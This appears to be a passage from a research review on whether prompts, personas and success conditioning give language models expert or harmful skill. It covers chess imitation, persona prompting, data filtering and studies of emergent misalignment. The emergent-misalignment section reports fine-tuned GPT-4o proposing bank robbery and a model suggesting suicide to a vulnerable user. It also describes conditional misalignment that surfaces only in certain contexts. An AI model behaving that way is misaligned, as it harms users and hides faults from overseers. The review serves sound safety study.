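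This is consistent with Russo's guarantee, which concerns the success rate rather than the average reward. In the gambling problem, success means earning exactly 1, and the share of attempts that do so rises from 50% under the original behaviour to 83% after conditioning, as Russo's theorem requires. But the aim is a high average reward, which also depends on how much the unsuccessful gambles lose, which the success label doesn't record.

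To fix this, Paster and colleagues group episodes so that an episode's group carries no information about chance events, then label each episode with its group's average return. In the gambling problem, a group could be all the episodes in which the agent made the same choice. They tested the method on the game Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes moved at random, with scores scaled so that 1 was the best possible average. Conditioning on the raw return scored 0.80 at best, and conditioning on the group average scored 0.99. On the number puzzle 2048, the scores were 0.57 and 0.81, respectively.

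Setting a very high threshold for success can make the problem worse by favouring erratic performers over good ones. Russo describes 100 options, one of which reliably gives a reward of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards vary widely and are often near 0 or 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the reliable option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical erratic one about 30%, so conditioning favours the reliable option. If the threshold is 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical erratic one about 6%.

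Russo gives a formula for any label that differs from the true aim. Relative to conditioning on the true aim, the improvement from a single choice changes by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{action-influence on the label}}{\text{action-influence on the true aim}}}\;\times\;\text{correlation}$$

where the correlation is between the effects of actions on the label and their effects on the true aim. If the action-influence on the label is four times as large and the correlation is 0.6, the model improves 1.2 times as much as it would with the correct label. With a correlation of 0.4, the factor falls to 0.8. A negative correlation makes the model worse than it was before.

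Conditioning on high ratings from people who can't check the answers selects authors who sound expert. How much real expertise those authors have depends on how strongly sounding expert correlates with being expert.

### Few examples at the top

When a user demands more evidence of skill, the model has fewer examples to learn from. In the table, 248 of 10,000 authors meet a requirement of one success, and only 13 meet a requirement of three. The calculation assumes a perfect imitator, but a real network has to use a small number of attempts to estimate what those 13 people would do.

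Weaker attempts can help when there are few strong ones to imitate. Chen and colleagues trained networks on a small sample of recorded play from Atari video games. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100. On the game Breakout, a network that imitated only the best 10% of the data scored 28.5, while a return-conditioned network trained on all the data scored 267.5. The second network probably did better because it could also learn how the game works from the poor episodes, although its scores varied widely between the three runs. On simulated robot tasks with more data, the two methods scored about the same on average.

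Bayes' rule gives no answer for requests for a return higher than any in the data, because the base distribution never produces one. The result then depends on how the network generalises. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues found that such requests sometimes produced returns above the best in the data, but the network scored only 2.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. The experiment shows that a model can exceed poor examples, but it is little evidence that a model could exceed human experts.

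Conditioning on return also makes it hard for a model to combine the good parts of different attempts. Suppose one person does the first half of a job brilliantly and then ruins it, while another starts badly and finishes brilliantly. Neither attempt has a high return, so a model trained on them learns little that links the good start to a high return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this problem of *trajectory stitching* the central limitation of Decision Transformers. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms avoid it by estimating the value of each intermediate state and passing those estimates backwards to earlier actions. Conditioning on overall success may therefore fail for a project that needs several specialists if nobody in the data completed the whole project, even when the data contains a good example of every part.

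### When the people in the data had different aims

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha et al., 2022) shows that a related method can make performance worse. The data come from agents with many different goals, and the developer labels each attempt with whatever it achieved. An attempt to reach the station that ended at the library becomes an example of how to reach the library.

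Training on this data is provably equivalent to averaging everyone's behaviour in a given situation, whatever they were trying to do, and then making the actions that tend to achieve the requested goal more likely. The second step always helps, but the averaging can lower performance by more than the second step raises it. In the paper's simplest example, with two goals, the final policies earned about 13% less reward than the original ones.

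The example of the experts shows how this fits with Russo's guarantee. Suppose only the 1% who succeed half the time were attempting the task, and everyone else achieves it by accident 2% of the time. Conditioning on one success gives a success rate of 11.7%. That is much better than the whole population's 2.48%, which is Russo's comparison, but much worse than the 50% for people who were trying, which is Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison. When the data contains only attempts at one goal, there are no different goals to average over, and Eysenbach and colleagues agree that conditioning improves the policy.

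The loss is largest when the goal is rare in the data. In a navigation task, agents received instructions to go to one destination nine times as often as the other. The resulting model learned a nearly ideal route to the common destination but not to the rare one. On an existing set of benchmark tasks, removing the effect of the averaging improved performance by a median of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% on versions in which some actions were much more common than others, and 62% on versions with unevenly distributed goals.

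Text from the internet is closer to the uneven versions, since few writers are attempting any given specialist task. But a prompt can state a purpose as well as a standard of success. In the example, conditioning on the author attempting the task would alone raise the success rate from 2.48% to 50%.

### Conditioning on skill in chess

Chess ratings make it possible to test whether an imitator can match the best people it learned from. The Maia networks are the most direct attempts to imitate players of a chosen strength. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced separate networks for rating bands from 1100 to 1900, each trained to predict the moves of players in its band. Each network was most accurate near the level it was trained on. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. That equalled the best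 result that either of two strong chess engines, Stockfish and Leela, achieved at any human level tested.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that receives both players' ratings. It predicted moves better than the original networks for 1100 and 1900 in almost every combination of ratings. *Playing Dumb* (2026) explains that this network sorts players into 11 categories and learns a vector for each, which changes how it processes a position. The top category includes everyone rated 2000 or more, so a user can't ask specifically for a grandmaster. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes Maia-3, addresses the shortage of strong players in the training data. Most of the recorded games come from the middle of the rating scale, so the researchers resampled them to represent every skill level equally.

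These projects mainly measured how well a network predicts human moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* also measured playing strength, using 7,483 Lichess games in which people played against several versions of Allie and a combination of the original Maia networks. The table shows how well each system performed against players rated about 2500.

| System | Estimated rating against 2500-rated players |
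|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the opponent's rating | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling moves at temperature 1 | 2136 |
| Allie, always choosing the most probable move | 2260 |
| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 2318 |
| Allie with search adapted to the position | 2528 |

Against players rated below 2100, the sampling version of Allie and the Maia networks were roughly evenly matched with their opponents. Conditioning on skill therefore works over most of the human range, but it fails at the top, where conditioning on a 2500 rating produces play at about 2136. Always choosing the most probable move, which acts as a vote among the players Allie imitates, adds about 120 points, but that version still lost 75% of its games against players rated above 2400. Asking for a stronger player can't make up for imperfect predictions of that player's moves. The same was true of Karvonen's internal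 skill direction, which hardly helped a small network in normal games.

Allie reached the level of its strongest opponents only when it searched ahead as well as predicting the next move. Before each move, the program explored an average of 50 possible continuations, using the network's estimates of who would win. It explored more in positions where the network predicted that a person would think for longer. The network had learned to make both estimates from human games, so the extra strength required no superhuman teacher.

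A likely reason is that a game record contains the moves a strong player chose but not the calculation behind them. Adaptive search also improved Allie's predictions of human moves for players rated 2300 and above, which suggests that the search reproduces some of that calculation. A shortage of data may also have contributed, since the researchers found that the number of available human games limited Allie's performance and that doubling the network's size made little difference.

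Neural networks can play chess at grandmaster level without explicit search if they have better training data than records of human games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks on 10 million games that Stockfish had annotated. Their best network reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. The annotations, which Stockfish had computed by search, estimated how good different moves were, whereas a human game record contains only the moves the players chose.

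## Does telling a model to be an expert, or a villain, give it that person's skill?

People often start a request to a chatbot by giving it a role, such as tax expert or maths teacher. The makers of the leading chatbots recommend this in their guidance, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal. In experiments, expert-persona prompting (telling a model in the prompt that it is an expert in some field) has changed how answers sound much more than how often they are right. If a model infers who is writing and continues accordingly, though, such a prompt ought to work much like giving a chess network a player's rating.

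### Why a label may add little

A chess rating is good evidence of skill because a website calculates it from results, whereas anyone can claim to be an expert. In the earlier task, 1% of authors are experts who succeed half the time, and everyone else succeeds 2% of the time. If the label "expert" appears on experts' text five times as often as on other people's, it multiplies the odds that the author is an expert by five. That raises the share of experts from 1% to 4.8%, but the expected success rate only from 2.5% to 4.3%.

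Post-training changes the starting point, because developers train the Assistant character to answer well whether or not the user asks for an expert. The second row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which post-training has already raised the weight on experts to 90%. The "expert" label multiplies the odds of an expert by five, and the "beginner" label divides them by five.

| Weight on experts before any label | No label | "Expert" label | "Beginner" label |
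|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (pure imitator) | 2.5% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 90% (after post-training) | 45.2% | 49.0% | 32.9% |

These invented numbers illustrate why a persona might lower a chatbot's performance more easily than raise it. If a model already answers mostly as an expert would, telling it to be an expert can improve its answers only a little, while telling it to play a beginner can make them much worse. Karvonen's chess network behaved similarly in normal games, where subtracting the skill direction hurt its play far more than adding it helped.

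Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide some evidence about which roles a model's default character resembles after post-training. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average internal activity for each. These averages differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. The direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the default Assistant lay close to the professional end. When prompted to be a lawyer or a researcher, the models typically took on the role but still described themselves as an AI.

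Telling a chatbot to "be a lawyer" therefore seems to move it a much shorter distance than telling it to "be a pirate". So expert labels may also have little effect on accuracy, but this is an inference, because Lu and colleagues mapped the characters but did not test how well each answered factual questions.

### Do expert personas make answers more accurate?

In an early study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023), Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They asked which answer it would choose if it were a particular kind of person. The model did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a neighbouring subject, and worse still as an expert in an unrelated field. But the study compared these experts only with other personas,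 such as "student" and "average person". Without results for the model with no persona, we can't tell whether the matching expert persona raised its score or the mismatched ones lowered it.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues included that comparison in *Principled Personas* (2025). They tested nine open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks containing 21,575 questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. They wrote one expert persona by hand for each task. They also had a language model generate personas for each question at three levels of specialisation, such as an expert in history, ancient history or Minoan civilisation.

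Expert personas usually made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Depending on the model and the type of persona, they either improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. The best result came from Llama-3.1-70B, which improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none when given experts at the middle level of specialisation. Gemma-2-27B, given the most specialised experts, got worse on 22% of tasks and better on 11%. Across all models and tasks, each extra level of specialisation raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

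Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% to 68.0% with a minimal persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one of their examples, a model without a persona correctly calculated the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a maths-expert persona, the same model claimed that nine outcomes give a total below 3, when only one does.

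Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions, which makes it worse at recalling what it learned in pre-training. Their results on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a language model marks out of ten, only partly fit this explanation. Expert personas lowered the coding score by 0.65 and the mathematics score by 0.10, as the explanation predicts. But they raised the reasoning score by 0.40, even though Hu and colleagues count reasoning without worked examples among the abilities that personas damage. The researchers attribute that gain to better formatting.

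The two studies reached different conclusions about whether an expert label usually reduces accuracy, and differences between their models and prompts may explain why. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-sentence labels, while Hu and colleagues generated descriptions of various lengths and found that longer ones reduced factual recall more. The losses they found were also larger in models trained more to follow system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Neither study found the large general improvement we would expect if a label could bring out expert skill that a model doesn't otherwise show.

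Even when an expert persona helps, expertise may not be the reason. Hu and colleagues also tested models trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. These models improved at reasoning, coding and science with *any* persona, and matching the persona to the subject made little difference. The researchers think the longer prompt led the models to reason more. A test of expert personas therefore needs to compare them with irrelevant personas as well as with no persona.

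### Lowering performance is easier

*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found that telling a model to be an expert didn't reliably improve its accuracy on difficult academic benchmarks. Telling it to be a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced its accuracy, and telling it to be an expert in the wrong field sometimes did too.

Salewski and colleagues had earlier asked ChatGPT to describe car models as people of various ages, and then had an image-recognition system use the descriptions to identify photographs of the cars. The system identified about 4% of the cars from the two-year-old persona's descriptions and 54.9% from the twenty-year-old's. ChatGPT wrote both sets, so when playing the two-year-old it must have left out knowledge it had. In a simple gambling game, Vicuna's winnings also rose with the persona's age up to 20, but did not change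 significantly between 20 and 60.

Models don't imitate ignorance very faithfully, however, and evidently can still use most of their knowledge when they play someone who shouldn't have it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues had models play people with six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate, and found that each step up added an average of 0.7 points. The whole range therefore adds about 3.5 points, surely much less than the difference between real people with no schooling and real graduates on the same questions. The largest Llama and Gemma models' scores followed the order of education on 51% to 88% of tasks, but the smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no clear relationship.

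Irrelevant details about a persona can affect accuracy more than its education does. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models one of twelve names or one of six favourite colours. For each task, they compared the worst result among the names, and the worst among the colours, with the result for no persona. Accuracy fell significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail, and the largest drop was almost 30 points. Picking the worst of twelve names exaggerates the effect of a typical name, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. If a name alone can change a model's score, then a small change after telling the model it is a physicist is weak evidence that it is imitating one.

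Lennart Meincke, one of Basil's co-authors, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected personas to help a lot when chatbots first appeared, but that "it matters less today". That would fit the second row of the table of success rates, since a persona label adds less to a model with better post-training. The weak effect of expert personas therefore gives little reassurance about misuse, because a novice who doesn't know how an expert would phrase a question may get most of the model's competence just by asking.

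### Sounding more expert

An expert persona does reliably change an answer's style. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, wrote 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered every question under four conditions:

- with no role;
- with a generic instruction to be an expert in the field;
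- with a role prompt that a program picked from a library of 38 by similarity to the question;
- with a role prompt that another language model picked from the closest matches.

A third model then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
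| Generic expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role picked by similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Role picked by a second model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity roughly cancel out. Answers with a specific role were longer and had more technical terms and caveats. This helped slightly when users wanted advice, where answers averaged 4.40 with roles picked by the second model and 4.38 with no role. It hurt when users wanted something explained, where the scores were 4.32 with those roles and 4.44 with no role.

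The model that scored the answers may have rated them as deeper only because of their length and vocabulary, in which case the persona would have made the answers seem more skilled without adding skill. A person who can't check the content might make the same mistake, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues warn that expert personas could lead users to trust a model too much.

Personas can also change which requests a model refuses. When Hu and colleagues told models to act as a "safety monitor", the refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. That 17.7-point increase is far larger than most effects of expert labels on accuracy. A villain persona might likewise change a model's apparent intentions without making it any better at causing harm.

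### Portrayed skill and practised skill

Novelists and screenwriters invent most of the villains who speak in text, and journalists, courts and victims write much of the text about real ones. When a prompt names a villain, the model usually has to predict the words of one of these outsiders. A novelist can write that a thief opened a safe in thirty seconds without knowing how a safe works, because the plot only needs the safe to be open. A model that imitates the novelist perfectly would learn how a master thief talks and how other characters react to him, but not how to open a safe.

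Manipulation is different because it is done with words, and the novelist has to write them. A convincing portrait of a manipulator may therefore contain real manipulative skill. But the novelist also writes the victim's replies, so the manipulator's words only have to make readers believe that the victim would give in, which is easier than making a real person give in.

Telling a model to be a villain may even make it less likely to imitate competent authors, by making it more likely to write fiction. A prompt written like a specialist's working notes would make it more likely to imitate them, whatever the user's motives.

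### Can models play villains convincingly?

The main experiment on villain role-play tested how faithfully models portray characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, collected 54,591 portrayals of characters from fiction, of which only 2.6% were villains. They tested models on 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Each model received a character profile and a scene, and was told to perform as an expert actor. Another language model listed the performance's inconsistencies with the character and deducted marks for each.

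| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

The largest drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models began to struggle with selfishness, not only with outright malice. They often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, two cunning rulers were supposed to probe each other for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with physical threats, while GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense battle of wits. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help.

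Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit and manipulation. Claude models, for example, ranked near the top for general conversation but much lower for playing villains. The rankings are some evidence for this explanation, but the experiment didn't compare versions of the same model with and without safety training.

Safety training also doesn't obviously explain why models lost more points when playing loyal moral paragons (3.43 on average) than when playing cruel villains (3.33) or manipulative ones (3.39). Overall, though, models lost slightly more points on negative traits than on positive ones, 3.41 against 3.16, so safety training may be part of the explanation. Villains might also be harder to play because there are fewer of them to learn from, or because their schemes require more planning.

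The study scored whether models stayed in character when told to act, so it measured neither harmful intent nor harmful skill. A model could get a high score with a scheme that would fool nobody outside the story. A model that plays a fictional schemer badly could still write a persuasive message when a user asks for one directly, because it would then be writing as the Assistant character.

### Fine-tuning that produces a villain

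Models can also take on harmful characters when nobody asks them to. In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered that GPT-4o turned malicious after training on insecure code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

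To find what had changed inside the model, the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. From 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that most strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. The most powerful, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. When they amplified it in ordinary GPT-4o, the model gave malicious answers in the style of "a comically evil character". Suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Most of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, satire or fiction.

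Wang and colleagues propose that the model learned these characters in pre-training, and that fine-tuning amplified them because the characters made the bad answers more likely. A reinforcement learning experiment supports this. When the researchers rewarded a model for incorrect answers, without showing it any examples to copy, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and can't describe a villain, so the model probably already contained much of the character.

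The features suggest that this character is largely a portrayal. "Rob a bank" is advice a cartoon criminal would give, and a competent fraudster would probably advise something else. But Wang and colleagues also trained models on subtly wrong advice, which contained more technical detail than the obviously wrong kind. These models gave fewer absurd answers and were slightly more misaligned. More careful bad examples may therefore produce a more plausible villain, although that wouldn't make the villain more skilled.

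The main test in this work measured whether the model expressed harmful intent. It used 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed a malicious wish to harm or control people, or if it promoted something illegal or unethical. A hopeless plan and a workable one could therefore get the same score. In a separate test, amplifying the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors. The amplification seems to have changed the model's character but left its knowledge much the same.

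Later replications confirmed emergent misalignment but found it inconsistent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised the rate of deception by 23.1 percentage points and misalignment on a general test by 13.4. Its experiments on open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters repeated each training run with a second random seed, and some models became significantly misaligned in only one of the two runs. Models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. Deception comes closer to a harmful skill than malicious opinions do, but a higher rate shows only that a model deceives more often, not that it deceives better.

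In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterward. This fits the idea that fine-tuning amplifies something already in the model, but it doesn't establish that what it amplifies is a character.

Wang and colleagues found that the effect was easy to reverse. Training a misaligned model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such results, because a model can get a low misalignment score on general questions and still have a harmful character that appears only in particular settings. Models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data appeared aligned on standard tests, but gave misaligned answers when the context resembled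 the coding tasks in their training. This happened more often when the mixture contained more insecure code.

### Help without malice

A model doesn't need a villain persona to help someone do harm. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. It scored 7% on the misalignment test because of problems in a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Like the ordinary version, it became broadly malicious only after fine-tuning on bad answers.

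Willingness and malice therefore need not occur together. Fine-tuning the willing model on wrong answers would make it sound more dangerous, but could easily make its advice less useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

Lu and colleagues found a similar separation between character and ability when they tried to make models safer. They kept the models in character by limiting how far the models' internal activity could move from the Assistant's normal range. This reduced harmful and bizarre responses without lowering the models' measured capabilities.

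## How much of expert harmful skill is written down where a model can learn it?

A prompt or persona can make a model more likely to imitate certain authors, but only those who left traces in the training data. The model may still use other people's text to piece together what an unrecorded expert knew, but it can't imitate that expert. Experts in persuasion, computer intrusion and weapons-relevant science have left very different records.

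### What experts leave behind

Persuaders work mostly in words, so a model can often learn from the work itself. Advertisements, campaign speeches, fundraising letters and sales scripts are all over the internet, but usually without their results. Readers of a fundraising letter can't tell how much money it raised, and most arguments on forums end without anybody reporting a change of mind. A model therefore has plenty of skilled persuasion to learn from but few of the labels that success conditioning needs. One exception is the Reddit forum Change My View, where users mark the replies that persuaded them.

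Computer intrusion leaves a more technical record. Security researchers publish the flaws they find, often with code, and firms that investigate break-ins describe what the intruders did. Anyone can run the code to see whether it works, and the result serves as a partial label of its quality. The big gap in this record is intrusions that nobody noticed, because no investigator reports on them and the intruders have good reason to keep quiet.

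University and company researchers publish an enormous scientific literature for peaceful purposes, and some of it also bears on weapons. The people who built weapons mostly worked in secret, and they learned part of their craft through hands-on practice.

### Learning from people who got caught

Accounts of crime over-represent the criminals whom the police caught. Suppose 10 of 100 offenders are skilled and 90 are careless, and the police solve 5% of the skilled offenders' crimes and 50% of the careless offenders' crimes. If each offender commits one crime, the court records will describe, on average, 45 careless offenders and 0.5 skilled ones. Skilled offenders are then 10% of all offenders but only about 1% of those in the records, and the records of their crimes describe occasions when something went wrong.

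A model trained on these records learns what caught offenders did. Asking it for a *successful* offender doesn't remove the bias, because the records contain few complete successes to imitate. A fraud that brought in a fortune before the arrest may also be mislabeled a success, even though arrest is what the next fraudster most wants to avoid.

Long careers weaken the bias. If everyone in the example keeps offending until they are caught or have committed 20 crimes, the police catch 64% of the skilled offenders and practically all of the others, so skilled offenders make up almost 7% of the people in the record. A trial or memoir may also cover their earlier, successful crimes.

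Criminologists have tried to avoid the problem by seeking offenders outside prison. For *Burglars on the Job* (1994), Wright and Decker interviewed 105 active burglars in St Louis, found through street contacts. Such a sample can include people the police have never caught, but only those willing to talk to a researcher. Burglary is also very different from the rare expertise at issue here.

The bias matters less for skills that have lawful uses. Professional security testers and virologists publish their successes under their own names, so a model can learn these skills from their work, and a user can supply the harmful intent. Probably the least is written about skills that only criminals need, such as staying undetected for years.

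### Know-how that nobody wrote down

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. The instruction to knead bread dough until it is elastic makes most sense to people who have already felt elastic dough. Laboratory work has many steps like this, and a written procedure also reflects the equipment and materials of the laboratory it came from. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on AI and biological risk, argues that the hard part is carrying out the instructions, since procedures have been published for decades.

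In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past weapons programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union. She concluded that gathering the relevant information and expertise did not guarantee success, because results also depended on how a programme organised and managed its work and on its social environment. She found the same constraints in the much smaller programmes of South Africa and the terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy hindered programmes further by restricting the spread of knowledge. In her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015), she argues that such programmes rarely met their sponsors' expectations, however large the investment.

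*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* reaches a similar conclusion about a former production facility in Kazakhstan. Money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure were not enough, because some of the necessary skill came from the experience of the people who worked there. *Book review*, a blogger's summary of Ouagrham-Gormley's book, stresses that programmes did not retain this kind of knowledge or share it effectively. If laboratories in the same programme didn't pass this know-how on to each other, little of it is likely to be on the internet.

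In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security. They say that people can put the elements of a successful project into words, and that current models can already guide a motivated user through them.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Ouagrham-Gormley explains why well-funded organisations did badly even with documents and trained staff, while Brent and McKelvey ask whether a model can describe the necessary steps. A model could describe every step correctly to someone who still couldn't carry them out. But nobody in the historical programmes could ask a language model for help when an experiment failed, so we can't tell from their record how much that would have helped.

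Whether a model can learn tacit know-how from text also depends on why it is tacit. Some of it is hard to put into words, and some belongs to a team that has worked together for years. But some is tacit only because formal papers leave it out, such as what usually goes wrong with a procedure and how to recognise it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, counts troubleshooting laboratory experiments as a type of tacit knowledge and includes questions about it. A problem missing from the scientific literature may still be well covered in a model's training data if hundreds of students have discussed it on forums. How far written advice can replace practice has to be tested with people in a laboratory, as in the trial described later with the evidence on biology.

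### How many documents a fact needs

A model may fail to learn a fact even when somebody has written it down. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around ten thousand. When the researchers retrained a model without some of these documents, its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell, so the correlation doesn't arise only because common facts are easier.

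These figures suggest that a model is much less likely to recall a detail from a single obscure report than one from a standard textbook. But they describe older models, and even those learned some rare facts, since BLOOM got a quarter of the questions right when only about ten training documents were relevant.

A model can sometimes learn a skill from scattered fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in the English documents it was trained on. French has regular patterns, and each phrase is evidence about them. A model couldn't work out an isolated fact, such as the date of an obscure treaty, in this way. An expert's skill presumably includes both regular patterns and isolated facts, so counting documents about a dangerous subject gives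 only a rough idea of what a model can learn about it.

### Removing the documents

Researchers can test where a model's knowledge came from by training two models that differ only in their documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models. The researchers used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on biology related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

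The keyword list flagged 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set that included ordinary web pages, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge using a harmless stand-in, the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark. They dropped 405 questions from the multiple-choice test because three other models could answer them from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model each answer option separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

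Anthropic ran a similar experiment with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document with a small classifier, removed those above a threshold, and trained a model from scratch on the rest. (This Chen is not the first author of *Decision Transformer*.)

| Test of hazardous knowledge | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of the above-chance score lost |
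|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | all of it |
| Chen and colleagues, multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |

Guessing scores 25% on each test. Filtering hardly reduced ordinary knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the average on four general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strongest filter. It rose to 57.9% with a milder version, which used a classifier to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on any of their tests of harmless abilities, which included chemistry and biology.

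The unfiltered models were not very knowledgeable, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until it could answer half of the original WMDP biology questions. The results are good evidence that these models got much of their specialist knowledge from specialist documents, but weaker evidence about practical skill, which multiple-choice questions hardly measure.

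Even the scores above chance may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about the hazardous subject, expecting this to suppress the models' knowledge, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

Rathi and Radford later tested whether larger models can work out the missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects, which would shrink the gap between filtered and unfiltered models as they grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, removing individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Filtering made the largest models slightly worse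 at biology but no worse at more distant subjects.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one thirtieth, presumably because many of the remaining documents, though on other subjects, contained a little medicine.

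Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one test, predicting how mutations affect a protein, the filtered models improved with size 99% as much as the unfiltered ones for non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins. The 36% is imprecise (the margin of error runs from 13% to 60%), but it suggests that a model can learn something about viruses from other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and some others showed almost none.

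So within this range of sizes, models did not make up for missing documents by reasoning from related material. But even the largest were far smaller than the leading commercial models, and none had gone through the long reinforcement learning that might teach a model to reason this way.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas tendencies such as toxicity don't depend on precise knowledge. They examined a model that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly more resistant to retraining, and it complied more readily with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance. Persuasion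 probably resembles toxicity in this respect, since people try to persuade one another in almost every kind of text. A developer couldn't remove persuasive writing without removing much of the training data.

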